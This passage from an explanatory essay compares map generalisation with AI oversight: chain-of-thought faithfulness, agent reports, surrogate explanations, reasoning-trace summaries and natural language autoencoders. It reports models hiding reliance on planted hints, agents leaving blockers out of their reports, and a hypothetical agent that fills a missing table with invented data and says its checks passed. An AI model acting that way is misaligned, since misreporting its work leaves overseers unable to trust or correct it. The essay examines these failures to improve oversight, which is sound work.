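Young repeated the experiment on the 12 open-weight models whose traces and answers the first section compared. Each model answered every question without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to a wrong option. If the answer switched to that option, Young counted the hint as the cause. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the trace acknowledged relying on the hint, and found that it did not in 30% of 10,276 cases. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgment rate, at 89.9%, and Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest, at 39.7%. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often.

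Young also scored the same cases with a second method, which accepted any trace containing a telltale phrase and sent only the rest to a panel of three models. The two methods disagree most about hints that apply social pressure:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
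| A Stanford professor favours this option | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata give this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the professor's row, nearly every trace counted as mentioning the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half as treating the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A trace can mention a fact without showing how much the answer depended on it, much as the yacht's screen displayed the word "Shoals" without making clear that there was a reef.

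However, some of the gap may come from the method. The panel received only the first 4,000 characters of each trace, roughly 1,000 tokens, while Qwen3.5-27B's median trace was 2,888 tokens long. Young gave Claude Sonnet 4 the same prompt, and if the traces were cut at the same point, it would have missed any later acknowledgement. The true share of omissions could be closer to the second method's 17% than to 30%.

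Results for DeepSeek-R1 also depended heavily on the set-up. Young found that the model acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that blunter hints, a more generous judge and updates to the model may explain the difference.

An overall rate can also mislead an overseer, as an average depth can mislead a navigator. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of hints overall, but 96.4% of hints about the grader and only 24.2% of hints about the professor. An overseer who knew only the overall rate would trust the model far too much when an expert's opinion had come up.

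Planted hints are artificial, and a model might treat them differently from the influences in ordinary work. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for the problem on standard benchmarks without planting hints. One sign of it is a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might agree that one river is longer than another, then agree to the reverse, with a sensible-looking argument for each. Something other than those arguments must be producing the "yes". Models trained to reason at length did better than others, but not perfectly.

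### Obstacles that agents leave out

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a file system or a web browser. When it finishes, the overseer usually reads a short report. A hazard may be an event during the task, such as the agent trying to open a file that was missing.

OpenAI found this kind of problem in the models it released in November 2026. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception". OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

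The new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and did about as well on most other alignment tests. But their reporting of obstacles got worse, so overseers can't infer a model's conduct from its reporting, or vice versa.

Unreported obstacles should be easier to catch than unreported hints. If an agent tries to open a missing file, the computer normally returns an error, which goes into a log that the agent did not write. Anyone can compare the report with the log, just as a chartmaker compares a chart with the soundings. There is no comparable record of why a model preferred one answer to another, so Young had to run each question without the hint as well to identify the cases where it mattered.

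### What a safety rule would ask of an agent's report

For agents, the chart rule might be that a report can understate how complete or certain the work was, but never overstate it. Suppose an agent has to copy 12 tables of customer records to a new system. It copies 11, but the file for the twelfth, the orders table, is missing, so the agent fills that table with invented entries to keep the software running.

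"The copy is complete" would clearly break the rule. "The copy was largely successful" is like printing the average depth, because it describes the 12 tables fairly as a group but doesn't warn the reader about the one that matters. Keeping the shallowest depth would mean starting with the worst result, which is that the orders table contains invented data because its source file was missing. The report could then cover the 11 successful tables in one sentence.

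The agent could also write, "I filled all 12 tables and ran the checks, and the checks passed." This would be true even if the checks only counted rows, but the overseer would assume that the tables contain real orders. To satisfy the stricter form of the chart rule, whoever tests the report has to check both whether each statement is accurate and what a reader would conclude from the report.

The agent must also keep the warning in every shorter version of the report. If the overseer first sees one line on a phone, the agent should mention the invented data in that line. A link to the full log, like chart bounds, shows where more detail exists but not that the detail includes a hazard. Overseers with 40 such links to get through will not open them all.

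Caution needs a limit in agents' reports, as it does in charts. The depth sounders on the racing yachts gave so many false readings in deep water that crews generally turned the alarms off. An agent that reports every slow download and retried command will train its overseer to skim. A reasonable limit would let the agent leave out an obstacle if the overseer had already allowed the way it got past the obstacle and the result is the same as it would have been without one. The agent would still have to report the invented orders, which meet neither condition.

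The analogy is weaker when it is unclear which error is safer. A ship that avoids a shoal that isn't there usually loses a little time, but an overseer who halts an ambulance-scheduling system because of an exaggerated warning could do real harm. The one-sided rule suits decisions about approving work, where a wrong refusal usually does less harm than a wrong approval. For decisions about stopping a system, both errors may be dangerous, so the report would need to avoid both overstating and understating the hazard.

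### Hazards that nobody listed

A rule for reporting hazards doesn't always need a complete list of them, which nobody could write in advance. Under the chart rule, chartmakers compare every sounding with what a reader would expect from the chart. This reveals anything too shallow, including rocks that nobody knew about before the survey.

Something similar could work for events in an agent's log. A program could find every command that failed, every step the agent skipped, every permission it was refused and every input it replaced, then check whether the report accounts for each. This would have caught the missing orders file even if nobody had thought of that file beforehand. It would also be more reliable than instructing the agent to mention obstacles, because it tests the finished report, while an instruction only makes the agent more likely to mention them. Some omissions remained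 possible even with OpenAI's added instructions.

The objection still applies to hazards that do not look like failures. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may get a message confirming success. An agent's log has no measure of danger as direct as depth on a nautical chart. Depth is a single number, lower values are more dangerous, and a ship's crew know how much water they need.

Two other methods from charting would help. Official charts keep some categories of information on the display at every scale. An agent might likewise always report certain actions, such as deletions, payments, messages to outsiders and changes to security settings, whether or not they succeeded. Ships' navigation systems also use the vessel's draught to separate safe water from unsafe. Similarly, an overseer could tell the agent beforehand what would change their decision, for example that they will not approve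 anything containing estimated figures.

Neither method would reveal that a professor's remark had swayed a model's answer, because the log doesn't record that influence as an event. An overseer who suspects the remark had an effect can run the question again without it, as Young did. For influences that nobody suspects, the overseer has no equivalent of a survey to compare the report with, so the objection stands.

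## Simplifying and smoothing: approximations with and without an error limit

A mapmaker who has decided which features to keep still has to draw them. A surveyed coastline may have a point every few metres, and at a small scale these run together into a fuzzy band. Two operations help with this, and mapmakers often use both on the same line. Simplifying only removes points. Smoothing, as Roth and colleagues define it, removes small kinks by moving points, adding new ones or replacing straight segments with curves, so a smoothed line can have more points than the original.

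The difference matters to anyone checking the map against the ground. If the mapmaker only deleted points, every point that remains is one a surveyor measured, whereas smoothing may leave no measured points on the line.

### Lines and tolerances

The Douglas–Peucker algorithm, which David Douglas and Thomas Peucker published in 1973, was one of the earliest successful ways to simplify a line by computer. The mapmaker first sets a tolerance, the largest error that the simplification may introduce. The steps are:

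1. Draw a straight segment between the two ends of the line.
2. Find the point on the original line that is furthest from this segment.
3. If that point is within the tolerance, delete every point between the ends. Otherwise keep it, split the line there and repeat the steps on each half.

Suppose the algorithm simplifies a line through (0, 0), (1, 0.2), (2, 1.5), (3, 0.3) and (4, 0), with a tolerance of 0.5. It first joins the two endpoints with a straight segment. The furthest point from that segment is (2, 1.5), at a distance of 1.5, which exceeds the tolerance, so the algorithm keeps the point and splits the line there. On the left, (1, 0.2) is 0.44 from the segment joining (0, 0) to (2, 1.5). On the right, (3, 0.3) is 0.36 from the segment joining (2, 1.5) to (4, 0). Both distances are within the tolerance, so the algorithm deletes both points and leaves (0, 0), (2, 1.5) and (4, 0).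 With a tolerance of 0.4, it would also have kept (1, 0.2).

The algorithm guarantees that no deleted point is further than the tolerance from the segment that replaced it, but with a large tolerance the new line can cross itself. The algorithm also ignores whatever is next to the line. Suppose the line in the example is a coast, with land above it. A house at (1, 0.5) is on land, because the coast passes below it at 0.2. The simplified coast passes above it at 0.75, which puts the house in the sea, although the error is within the tolerance. The rule for nautical charts is stricter in this respect, since it allows errors only on the safe side.

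The Visvalingam–Whyatt algorithm, from the early 1990s, ranks points by area instead of distance. It calculates the area of the triangle each point forms with its two neighbours and deletes the point with the smallest triangle. Then it recalculates the areas for the neighbours and repeats, until the line has as few points as the mapmaker wants or the smallest triangle is larger than a chosen area. In the example, the three middle points have areas of 0.55, 1.25 and 0.45. The algorithm deletes (3, 0.3) and then (1, 0.2), which leaves the same three points as before.

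The two methods treat narrow spikes differently. A spike 5 units tall and 0.2 wide at the base has an area of 0.5, while a gentle bump 0.4 tall and 10 wide has an area of 2. Visvalingam–Whyatt deletes the spike first because its area is smaller. Douglas–Peucker, with a tolerance of 0.5, keeps the spike and deletes the bump. A sailor would want Douglas–Peucker if the spike is a long, thin headland.

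Smoothing has no built-in limit on how far it can move the line. One simple way to smooth the example is to replace each middle point's height with the average of that height and its two neighbours'. The peak drops from 1.5 to 0.67, more than the tolerance of 0.5 would have allowed. The line still has five points, but nobody measured the three in the middle. A mapmaker can check afterwards how far the line has moved.

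### Surrogates that are accurate on average

A surrogate, the simple stand-in for a complex model, is often a short sum. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a model that offers an applicant a loan at 8% interest. The surrogate gets that rate by subtracting 3 points for low debts and adding 11 for a short credit history.

A surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the model's. Fidelity is a weaker property than faithfulness, because two models can produce identical outputs in different ways.

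One of the most prominent methods for building surrogates is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which dates from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). A large model may be too complicated for any short sum to imitate everywhere, so LIME tries to imitate it only near one case. To explain a decision about one loan application, it makes many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and looks for the simple model g that minimises

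L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

Here f is the complex model and x is the application. The weights π_x are largest for the copies most like x. L measures the mismatch between f and g, usually as the weighted sum of their squared differences on the copies. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses. In the 2016 experiments, people without expertise used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would work better in the real world.

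L adds up errors over all the copies, so it can be low even when one error is very large. Suppose there are 100 copies with equal weights, and the model's output is a probability of default. Surrogate A is wrong by 0.01 on 99 copies and by 0.9 on the last. Surrogate B is wrong by 0.1 on every copy. The average squared error is 0.0082 for A and 0.01 for B, so if both are equally simple, LIME selects A. An overseer reading A could believe that an applicant has a 5% risk of default when the model's figure is 95%. A mapmaker's tolerance of 0.5 would have ruled out A and allowed B.

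A surrogate can be wrong even about the application the overseer asked about. Koriche and colleagues found that LIME's surrogates systematically failed to reproduce the model's output for the case they were meant to explain. Douglas–Peucker, by comparison, never moves the ends of the line it simplifies.

Looking only at copies very close to the case does not solve the problem. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) tested LIME on data shaped like two interlocking crescents and found that its fidelity was worse close to the case than further away, because the model's behaviour elsewhere had influenced the surrogate. But in *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found that the surrogate could degenerate as the neighbourhood shrank. This is unsurprising, since almost every copy then has a weight near zero, leaving little to fit. They redesigned the method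 to work in small neighbourhoods.

LIME also picks its copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations, as *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes. Readers who notice this cannot tell whether LIME or the model is unstable, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME.

### Putting a limit on a surrogate's error

Much of the later work changed the type of surrogate or how copies are chosen. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists many variants: Anchors produces if-then rules, LORE builds a decision tree, and GLIME changes the sampling to get steadier results. Such changes can improve the typical match between the surrogate and the model, but that improvement doesn't limit how bad the worst match can be.

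Koriche and colleagues add two strict requirements. The surrogate must give exactly the model's output for the case being explained, and it may use no more than k features. Suppose the model approves an applicant and the explanation is high income and low debts. If the model would refuse 2% of applicants with both, the explanation has what they call a relevance error of 0.02. They prove that relevance error is at most (1 + e^−σ)^k times the surrogate's average error, where σ sets how tightly the test cases cluster around that case.

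With five features and no clustering (σ = 0), the multiplier is 32, which is too large to be very useful. With σ = 3, it is only 1.27. In experiments, both of their algorithms had lower relevance error than LIME, although LIME sometimes had better average fidelity. But relevance error is also an average, so it can be low even when a few cases have large errors.

*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) offers the closest equivalent of the mapmaker's tolerance. Its method starts with the largest acceptable gap between surrogate and model, then looks for a box around the case being explained within which the gap never exceeds that limit. For a loan, the box might be incomes from £30,000 to £45,000 and debts below £5,000. An overseer would then know not to apply the explanation to someone earning £60,000. The box can also show that a surrogate wrongly treats a feature as unimportant,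 because the explanation will stop holding as soon as that feature changes.

Such limits are much harder to establish for a model than for a line. Douglas–Peucker can measure every point on a line because the number of points is finite, but even a small box contains infinitely many possible inputs, so someone who can only run the model on chosen inputs can't test them all. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (2024) therefore aims to certify a region with high probability rather than certainty.

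### Simplifying an equation step by step

Measuring what each simplification loses is easier when the original model is itself a formula. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) started from equations that a computer had learned from financial data to predict defaults and fraud. Each equation raises every feature to a power and multiplies the results. The exponent's sign shows whether the feature raises or lowers the risk, and its size shows how strongly. The longest equation had 42 features, so few people would want to read it, even though nothing in it was hidden.

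Lumadjeng and colleagues made four simpler versions of each equation:

- The pruned equation keeps only the features with the largest exponents. On the loan data, this left six or seven of the 42.
- The directional rule also drops the sizes of the exponents and keeps their signs: "predict default when total interest received is high, total payment is low", and so on.
- The scorecard turns each remaining feature into a yes-or-no condition worth one to five points, and flags anyone whose total reaches a threshold.
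- The tally counts how many conditions hold, with no points.

They scored each version on accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy is the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a classifier ranks defaulters or fraudsters above everyone else. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the share of defaulters or fraudsters in the data. Fidelity is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares how the simple version and the full equation order every pair of people. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Each cell below gives accuracy, then fidelity.

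| Version | Loan default | Account fraud | Credit default | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 0.886 / 1 | 0.647 / 1 | 0.380 / 1 | 0.677 / 1 |
| Pruned equation | 0.885 / 0.846 | 0.647 / 0.845 | 0.377 / 0.820 | 0.675 / 0.698 |
| Directional rule | 0.642 / 0.568 | 0.639 / 0.831 | 0.381 / 0.744 | 0.621 / 0.614 |
| Scorecard | 0.329 / 0.206 | 0.333 / 0.670 | 0.303 / 0.375 | 0.018 / 0.259 |
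| Tally | 0.300 / 0.196 | 0.291 / 0.656 | 0.334 / 0.530 | 0.017 / 0.406 |
| Random ranking | 0.101 / 0 | 0.094 / 0 | 0.221 / 0 | 0.002 / 0 |

Pruning reduced accuracy by at most 0.003 in these figures. (The paper's text gives 0.008 for account fraud, but its table lists that as the loss from the directional rule.) Turning amounts into yes-or-no conditions reduced accuracy the most. Lumadjeng and colleagues put nearly every cut-off at the median and did not look for better ones, so a carefully designed scorecard would probably do better than theirs.

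The comparison also makes the directional rule look better than it is. The rule is worded only in terms of "high" and "low", but the version Lumadjeng and colleagues tested multiplied and divided the exact amounts. Someone applying the rule by hand as written would have to decide what counts as high, and would get something closer to the tally.

Accuracy and fidelity differed most clearly on credit default, where the directional rule was as accurate as the full equation but had a fidelity of only 0.744. Accuracy compares a ranking with what people actually did, so it changes only when a defaulter and a non-defaulter swap places. Fidelity compares the ranking with the full equation's, so every swap affects it. About 22% of the people in that dataset defaulted, so in roughly two thirds of all pairs both people defaulted or neither did. A rule can reorder those pairs without losing accuracy.

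Accuracy is the measure that matters if the bank discards the equation and decides by the rule. The explanation is then faithful because the rule is now the model. If the bank still decides by the equation and shows people the rule as the reason, the rule needs to be measured by its fidelity, because good accuracy is little evidence that the reason is true.

Dropping the sizes of the exponents can also make a trivial feature decisive. In one of the account-fraud equations, the exponent was 0.56 for the number of accounts sharing an internet address and 0.01 for the customer's sex. Going from the bottom to the top of the scale multiplies the score by almost 50 for the first feature and by about 1.07 for the second. The tally made from this equation has four equal conditions, including sex, and flags a customer only if all four hold, so it can never flag anyone of the other sex, although sex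 hardly affected the original model.

Limits on some of these losses can be calculated in advance. Suppose someone prunes two features with exponents of 0.02 and 0.03. Lumadjeng and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the score then changes by at most L × (0.02 + 0.03), where L depends on how they scaled the features and is about 4.6 here. The score itself changes by a factor of no more than 1.26 for any applicant. This is a limit on the worst error, like the tolerance for a line. It also justifies pruning the smallest exponents first, since that keeps the limit as low as possible. It doesn't guarantee that pruning will preserve the ranking or the accuracy, so Lumadjeng and colleagues chose how far to prune by checking accuracy on separate data.

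For the directional rule, they can predict only the typical loss. They use the exponents and the way the features vary together to calculate ρ, the correlation between the logarithms of the full and directional scores. The predicted fidelity is then (2/π) × arcsin ρ. The predictions were off by 0.017 on average on three of the datasets, but by 0.236 on account fraud, because its main features were small whole numbers and many customers had tied scores.

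Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed the versions for loan default and account fraud to 36 people, without accuracy figures. For every version, 92% to 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. Respondents found all three rules easier than the pruned equation. When asked which they would use in practice, the 14 people with a background in finance or risk chose the directional rule 57% of the time and a scorecard or tally 29% of the time. The 20 AI researchers chose a scorecard or tally 72% of the time and the directional rule 18%. (The other two people belonged to neither group.) The AI researchers therefore mostly preferred the versions that had lost the most. The sample is small, the preferences are only stated ones, and the study didn't test whether people rely too much on a simple rule once they have it.

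### Summaries of reasoning traces

Summarising a reasoning trace is more like smoothing than simplifying. The summaries that AI companies provide contain new sentences, so a reader can't assume that the model wrote any particular sentence. Copying out only the important sentences would be like deleting points from a line on a map, because everything left would be the model's own words.

Anthropic describes Claude's thinking as trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning those that fail. The sample summary in its documentation, for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, is five lines of arithmetic with no wrong turns. Claude may have made none on such an easy problem, but a reader cannot tell from the summary.

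When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in 2025, it summarised only the longest traces, around 5% of the total, according to the system card quoted in the forum discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*. It now summarises every trace it shows through its API.

Hesitation in a trace can be useful to an overseer. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) describes a way to estimate how unsure a model is by comparing how often hedging words and answer-checking words appear in its trace. Models hedge with different words, so the method builds a separate word list for each model. If a summariser removes the hedges, the same calculation on the summary could make a doubtful answer look confident.

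There is very little evidence on how much hedging, backtracking and self-correction these summaries remove. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) contains a rare direct comparison and reports signs that a weaker model wrote the summaries, but it covers only 33 traces, all from competition mathematics. Other evidence comes from different kinds of text.

*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) counted hedges in transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos before and after a language model summarised them. Conversational hedges became less common and formal ones slightly more common, but hedging declined overall. If reasoning traces behave the same way, "hmm, wait, that can't be right" would tend to disappear, and "this may be incorrect" might take its place. The second phrase expresses doubt but doesn't show that the model revised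 its reasoning. Screening, another form of compression in the study, made no significant difference to hedging, so the loss isn't inevitable.

Summaries can also become more accurate by leaving out uncertain material. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human-written summaries beat those of five language models on faithfulness to the source in 68% of comparisons. When the models revised their drafts, the figure fell to 64%. The paper suggests that the models had cut material they were unsure about, sometimes at the expense of coverage, but an overseer may need that material.

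For reasoning models, the best measurements concern final answers, which come after the trace and are much shorter, though they are not summaries of it. Young found a hint's keywords in the trace but not in the answer in 38.7% of cases when the hint cited a professor, and in 72.2% when it cited the model's own earlier answer. Part of that gap may again come from ordinary words on the keyword lists, such as "previously". Still, it suggests that an overseer should not expect shortening to preserve every kind of information equally well.

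A summariser's instructions also affect what it leaves out. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) condenses traces for other models to use. Under one of its prompts, the summariser must give at most seven steps and remove failed attempts. Under another, it must describe the mistakes, why they were tempting and how to avoid them. An AI company could likewise tell its summariser to report every reversal in the reasoning, which would add a few lines to the summary.

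Developers can at least find out how heavily a trace was condensed. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), and Anthropic charges for the full trace even when it returns only a summary. If a 10,000-token trace has a 200-token summary, the ratio is 50 to 1. A reader who knows this ratio, like one who knows a map's scale, can expect missing detail but can't tell which detail is missing.

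Researchers could measure the loss directly with open-weight models. They would mark every hedge, reversal and correction in a few thousand raw traces, summarise the traces, and count how many of the marked items survive. They could also use Douglas and Peucker's procedure to write better summaries. The summariser would start with just the question and the answer, find the step in the trace that would most surprise someone who had read only those, and add it. It would repeat this until no remaining step would surprise a reader of the summary by more than a set amount. A reversal halfway through would then stay in for the same reason as the peak at (2, 1.5). This would require a way to measure surprise as reliably as mapmakers measure distance.

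## Grouping and naming: map classes, feature clusters and descriptions in words

Simplifying and smoothing change a feature's shape but keep it separate from its neighbours. Mapmakers also combine features. They may merge two neighbouring woods into one, aggregate forty houses into a grey block for the village, or reclassify oak, beech and pine woods as "woodland".

Merging, aggregating and reclassifying all remove distinctions, but a label can add information that the shapes on the map do not contain, such as the fact that a grey block is a market town.

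### Six districts and two maps

Statistical maps rely heavily on reclassifying. A mapmaker showing poverty rates usually sorts them into a few classes and gives each a colour. The values that separate the classes are called class breaks. Monmonier argues in *Lying with Maps* (2005) that classification can reveal a meaningful spatial trend or promote a misleading interpretation.

Suppose six districts lie in a row from west to east, and the mapmaker wants three classes. One method divides the range of rates into equal intervals, here 4–10%, 10–16% and 16–22%. The quantile method instead puts the same number of districts in each class.

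| District | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate | 4% | 5% | 6% | 7% | 8% | 22% |
| Class with equal intervals | low | low | low | low | low | high |
| Class with quantiles | low | low | middle | middle | high | high |

With equal intervals, the map shows one poor district next to five that look identical, even though E's rate is double A's. With quantiles, poverty seems to rise steadily towards the east, and E has the same colour as F, although F's rate is nearly three times as high. Both maps are accurate, so a mapmaker who wants to persuade can pick whichever suits the argument.

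Deluca and Nelson's textbook chapter *Little lies* shows the same effect with three maps of poverty data from the 2000 US census. The maps use the same data, colours and number of classes, and differ only in whether the class breaks come from equal intervals, quantiles or natural gaps in the data. Yet each gives a very different impression of poverty in the country.

The boundaries of the districts matter too. Suppose the six districts have equal populations and the government publishes rates for larger zones. If it groups the districts in pairs, the zone containing E and F has a rate of 15%. If it groups them in threes, the zone containing D, E and F has a rate of 12.3%. Under an aid programme for zones above 14%, E and F would receive money with the first grouping but no district would with the second, even though everyone's income is the same in both cases.

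Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Deluca and Nelson illustrate it with deaths from respiratory disease in Ottawa, which form different patterns when mapped by health department area, by neighbourhood and by census tract. They also warn against the ecological fallacy, the assumption that what is true of a group is true of its members. Someone who knew only the 15% figure might think E is a poor district, although its rate is 8%.

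### Many features under one name

Researchers make similar choices in a pruned attribution graph when they combine features that seem to play the same role into one node and give it a name such as "Texas". Ameisen and colleagues did this by hand. Probe prompting, a method tried on Gemma 2 2B, automates most of the work.

In one example, the model completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A language model first lists the concepts involved, such as Dallas, Texas and capital, and a person vets the list. The software then runs short test prompts about each concept, records which word makes each feature most active, and uses fixed thresholds to sort the features into groups and name them. For example, a name like "Say (Austin)" means that the feature pushes the model towards that word. A feature can get this kind of name only if it peaks on function words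 such as "is" in at least half of the test prompts. A feature just below that threshold gets a different kind of name from one just above it, much as D and E get different colours on the quantile map.

The method's developer scored the results on five prompts. The replacement score, which measures how much of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt, averaged 0.70 for the pruned graphs and 0.54 for the grouped versions (0.53 in the developer's summary). The completeness score, which gives partial credit for partly explained nodes, fell from 0.90 to 0.83.

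These scores are a poor measure of whether the groups make sense. The developer grouped the 172 features from a prompt about Michael Jordan in two other ways, by similarity of activity and by layer, and the scores barely changed, because they depend on which features are in the diagram, not on how they are grouped. Giving a group the wrong name, such as calling the Texas group "France", would not change the scores either.

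To call a group "Texas" is to predict that its features will respond to Texas in other prompts, and that changing them will change what the model does about Texas. The same data can suggest more than one name. An automatic labelling tool called one feature in the Dallas graph "AssemblyCulture", while probe prompting called it "(texas) related". The texts that activated the feature most included a Texas government document, which fits the second name but does little to settle which name is right.

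A better test is to change the features and see what the model does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic experiment of this kind on Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic's researchers suppressed the Texas feature and substituted one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature's name had been wrong, the experiment would probably have exposed it. The developer of probe prompting planned such tests but had not yet run them.

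### Describing a model's state in sentences

A name of one or two words conveys little. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in whole passages instead. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a model's state at one layer and one token.

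An autoencoder is a pair of networks, one that compresses its input and one that rebuilds the input from the compressed version. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed version is ordinary English. Both networks start as copies of the model under study, which stays unchanged. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a word and describes it in a few short passages. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that description and produces a list of numbers. Training rewards the pair for making the numbers match the original activation.

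If h is an activation, h̄ is the average activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A reconstructor that always produced the average, whatever the words were, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If always producing the average gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the trained reconstructor's is 0.15, the trained reconstructor scores 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8.

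Training has two stages. In the first, the warm start, Claude reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation and learns to favour those from which the reconstructor best reproduces it, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. This stage also penalises the verbalizer for straying far from the style it learned in the warm start.

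Researchers cannot check a description directly, since nobody knows what an activation means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the announcement of the method, gives this as the reason for using a reconstructor, and counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The reconstructor has no information about a particular activation except the words, so anything it gets right about that activation must have come from them. False statements should make the reconstruction less accurate, so the verbalizer should learn to stop making them. The technical paper is more cautious and points out that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the text to be true, or even readable.

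Some of the evidence supported this hope. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims from descriptions one at a time, deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. The descriptions also became more informative during training. But the verbalizer kept making things up, which researchers call confabulation, and its rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. For example, given a text about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the text did not mention.

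The verbalizer was more reliable about themes than about specifics. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) found that for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people, places and other entities, and 24% of claims about details.

### Better reconstruction, more confabulation

Lek, Xia and colleagues reported in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026) that they had repeated the training on the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. They used a language model as the judge in three tests.

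- For usefulness, the judge saw only the description. It answered questions about the original text, picked the text's real continuation from ten options, and predicted whether the model had answered, refused or asked for clarification.
- For support, the judge also saw the original text. It split the description into claims and marked each one as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The share of claims in the last two groups is the assertion risk.
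- For writing quality, the judge saw only the description and counted defects such as unfinished sentences and contradictions.

The descriptions did become more useful. Lek and colleagues paired texts that share most of their words but differ in meaning, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked the judge a question about one text, giving it either the right description or the one for the other text. At the start of the second training stage, the right description typically made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the wrong description did. Within a few hundred training steps, the ratio was between three and eleven. The increase came mostly from the wrong descriptions misleading the judge more, and partly from the right ones helping more.

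Confabulation also rose. Lek and colleagues combined the growth in assertion risk and writing defects into one index, which correlated with the reconstruction score over the course of training at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise during the same training run will be correlated, and the index mixes false claims with bad writing. But assertion risk also increased when measured separately.

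One text explained that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer correctly described the text as giving someone's real name, but in a single passage it gave that name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

The table gives the final assertion risk for Anthropic's released NLAs, the reruns, and Flow-NLA, the remedy Lek and colleagues propose.

| Model | Anthropic's release | Rerun | Flow-NLA |
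|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | no release | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The judge skipped claims about the model's hidden computation, so these figures cover only claims that someone could check against the text. The skipped claims matter most to an overseer, and they could be more or less accurate than the ones the judge checked.

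The rise in confabulation conflicts with the flat rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw in Claude models. The difference may come from the judging or from the models, which are much smaller here. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on Qwen2.5-7B and found that plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end.

### Rewarding more than a single best guess

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to information that can't improve the reconstruction score. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, always with length 1. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the reconstructor has to output one direction. If it outputs east, its squared error is 0 when the truth is east and 4 when the truth is west, for an average of 2. Without any description, the four possible errors from guessing east are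 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the verbalizer's score doesn't improve even though its description is true and useful.

Flow-NLA also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and trains it to remove the noise with the help of the description. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" is enough for the reconstructor to choose east. The verbalizer's reward depends on how well the reconstructor removes the noise, summed over many noise levels.

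On all three models, Flow-NLA's assertion risk was 8.5 to 17 percentage points lower than the rerun's. Writing defects grew less, and accuracy on questions about the text was about the same. Predictions of the model's own behaviour got slightly worse for Qwen and Apertus and slightly better for Gemma.

That is a real improvement, but at least six claims in ten still lacked support. Neither the old reward nor the new one checks claims against the text, and Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new one may still favour unsupported wording. It is not yet clear why the new reward reduces confabulation.

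### How little truth a good reconstruction needs

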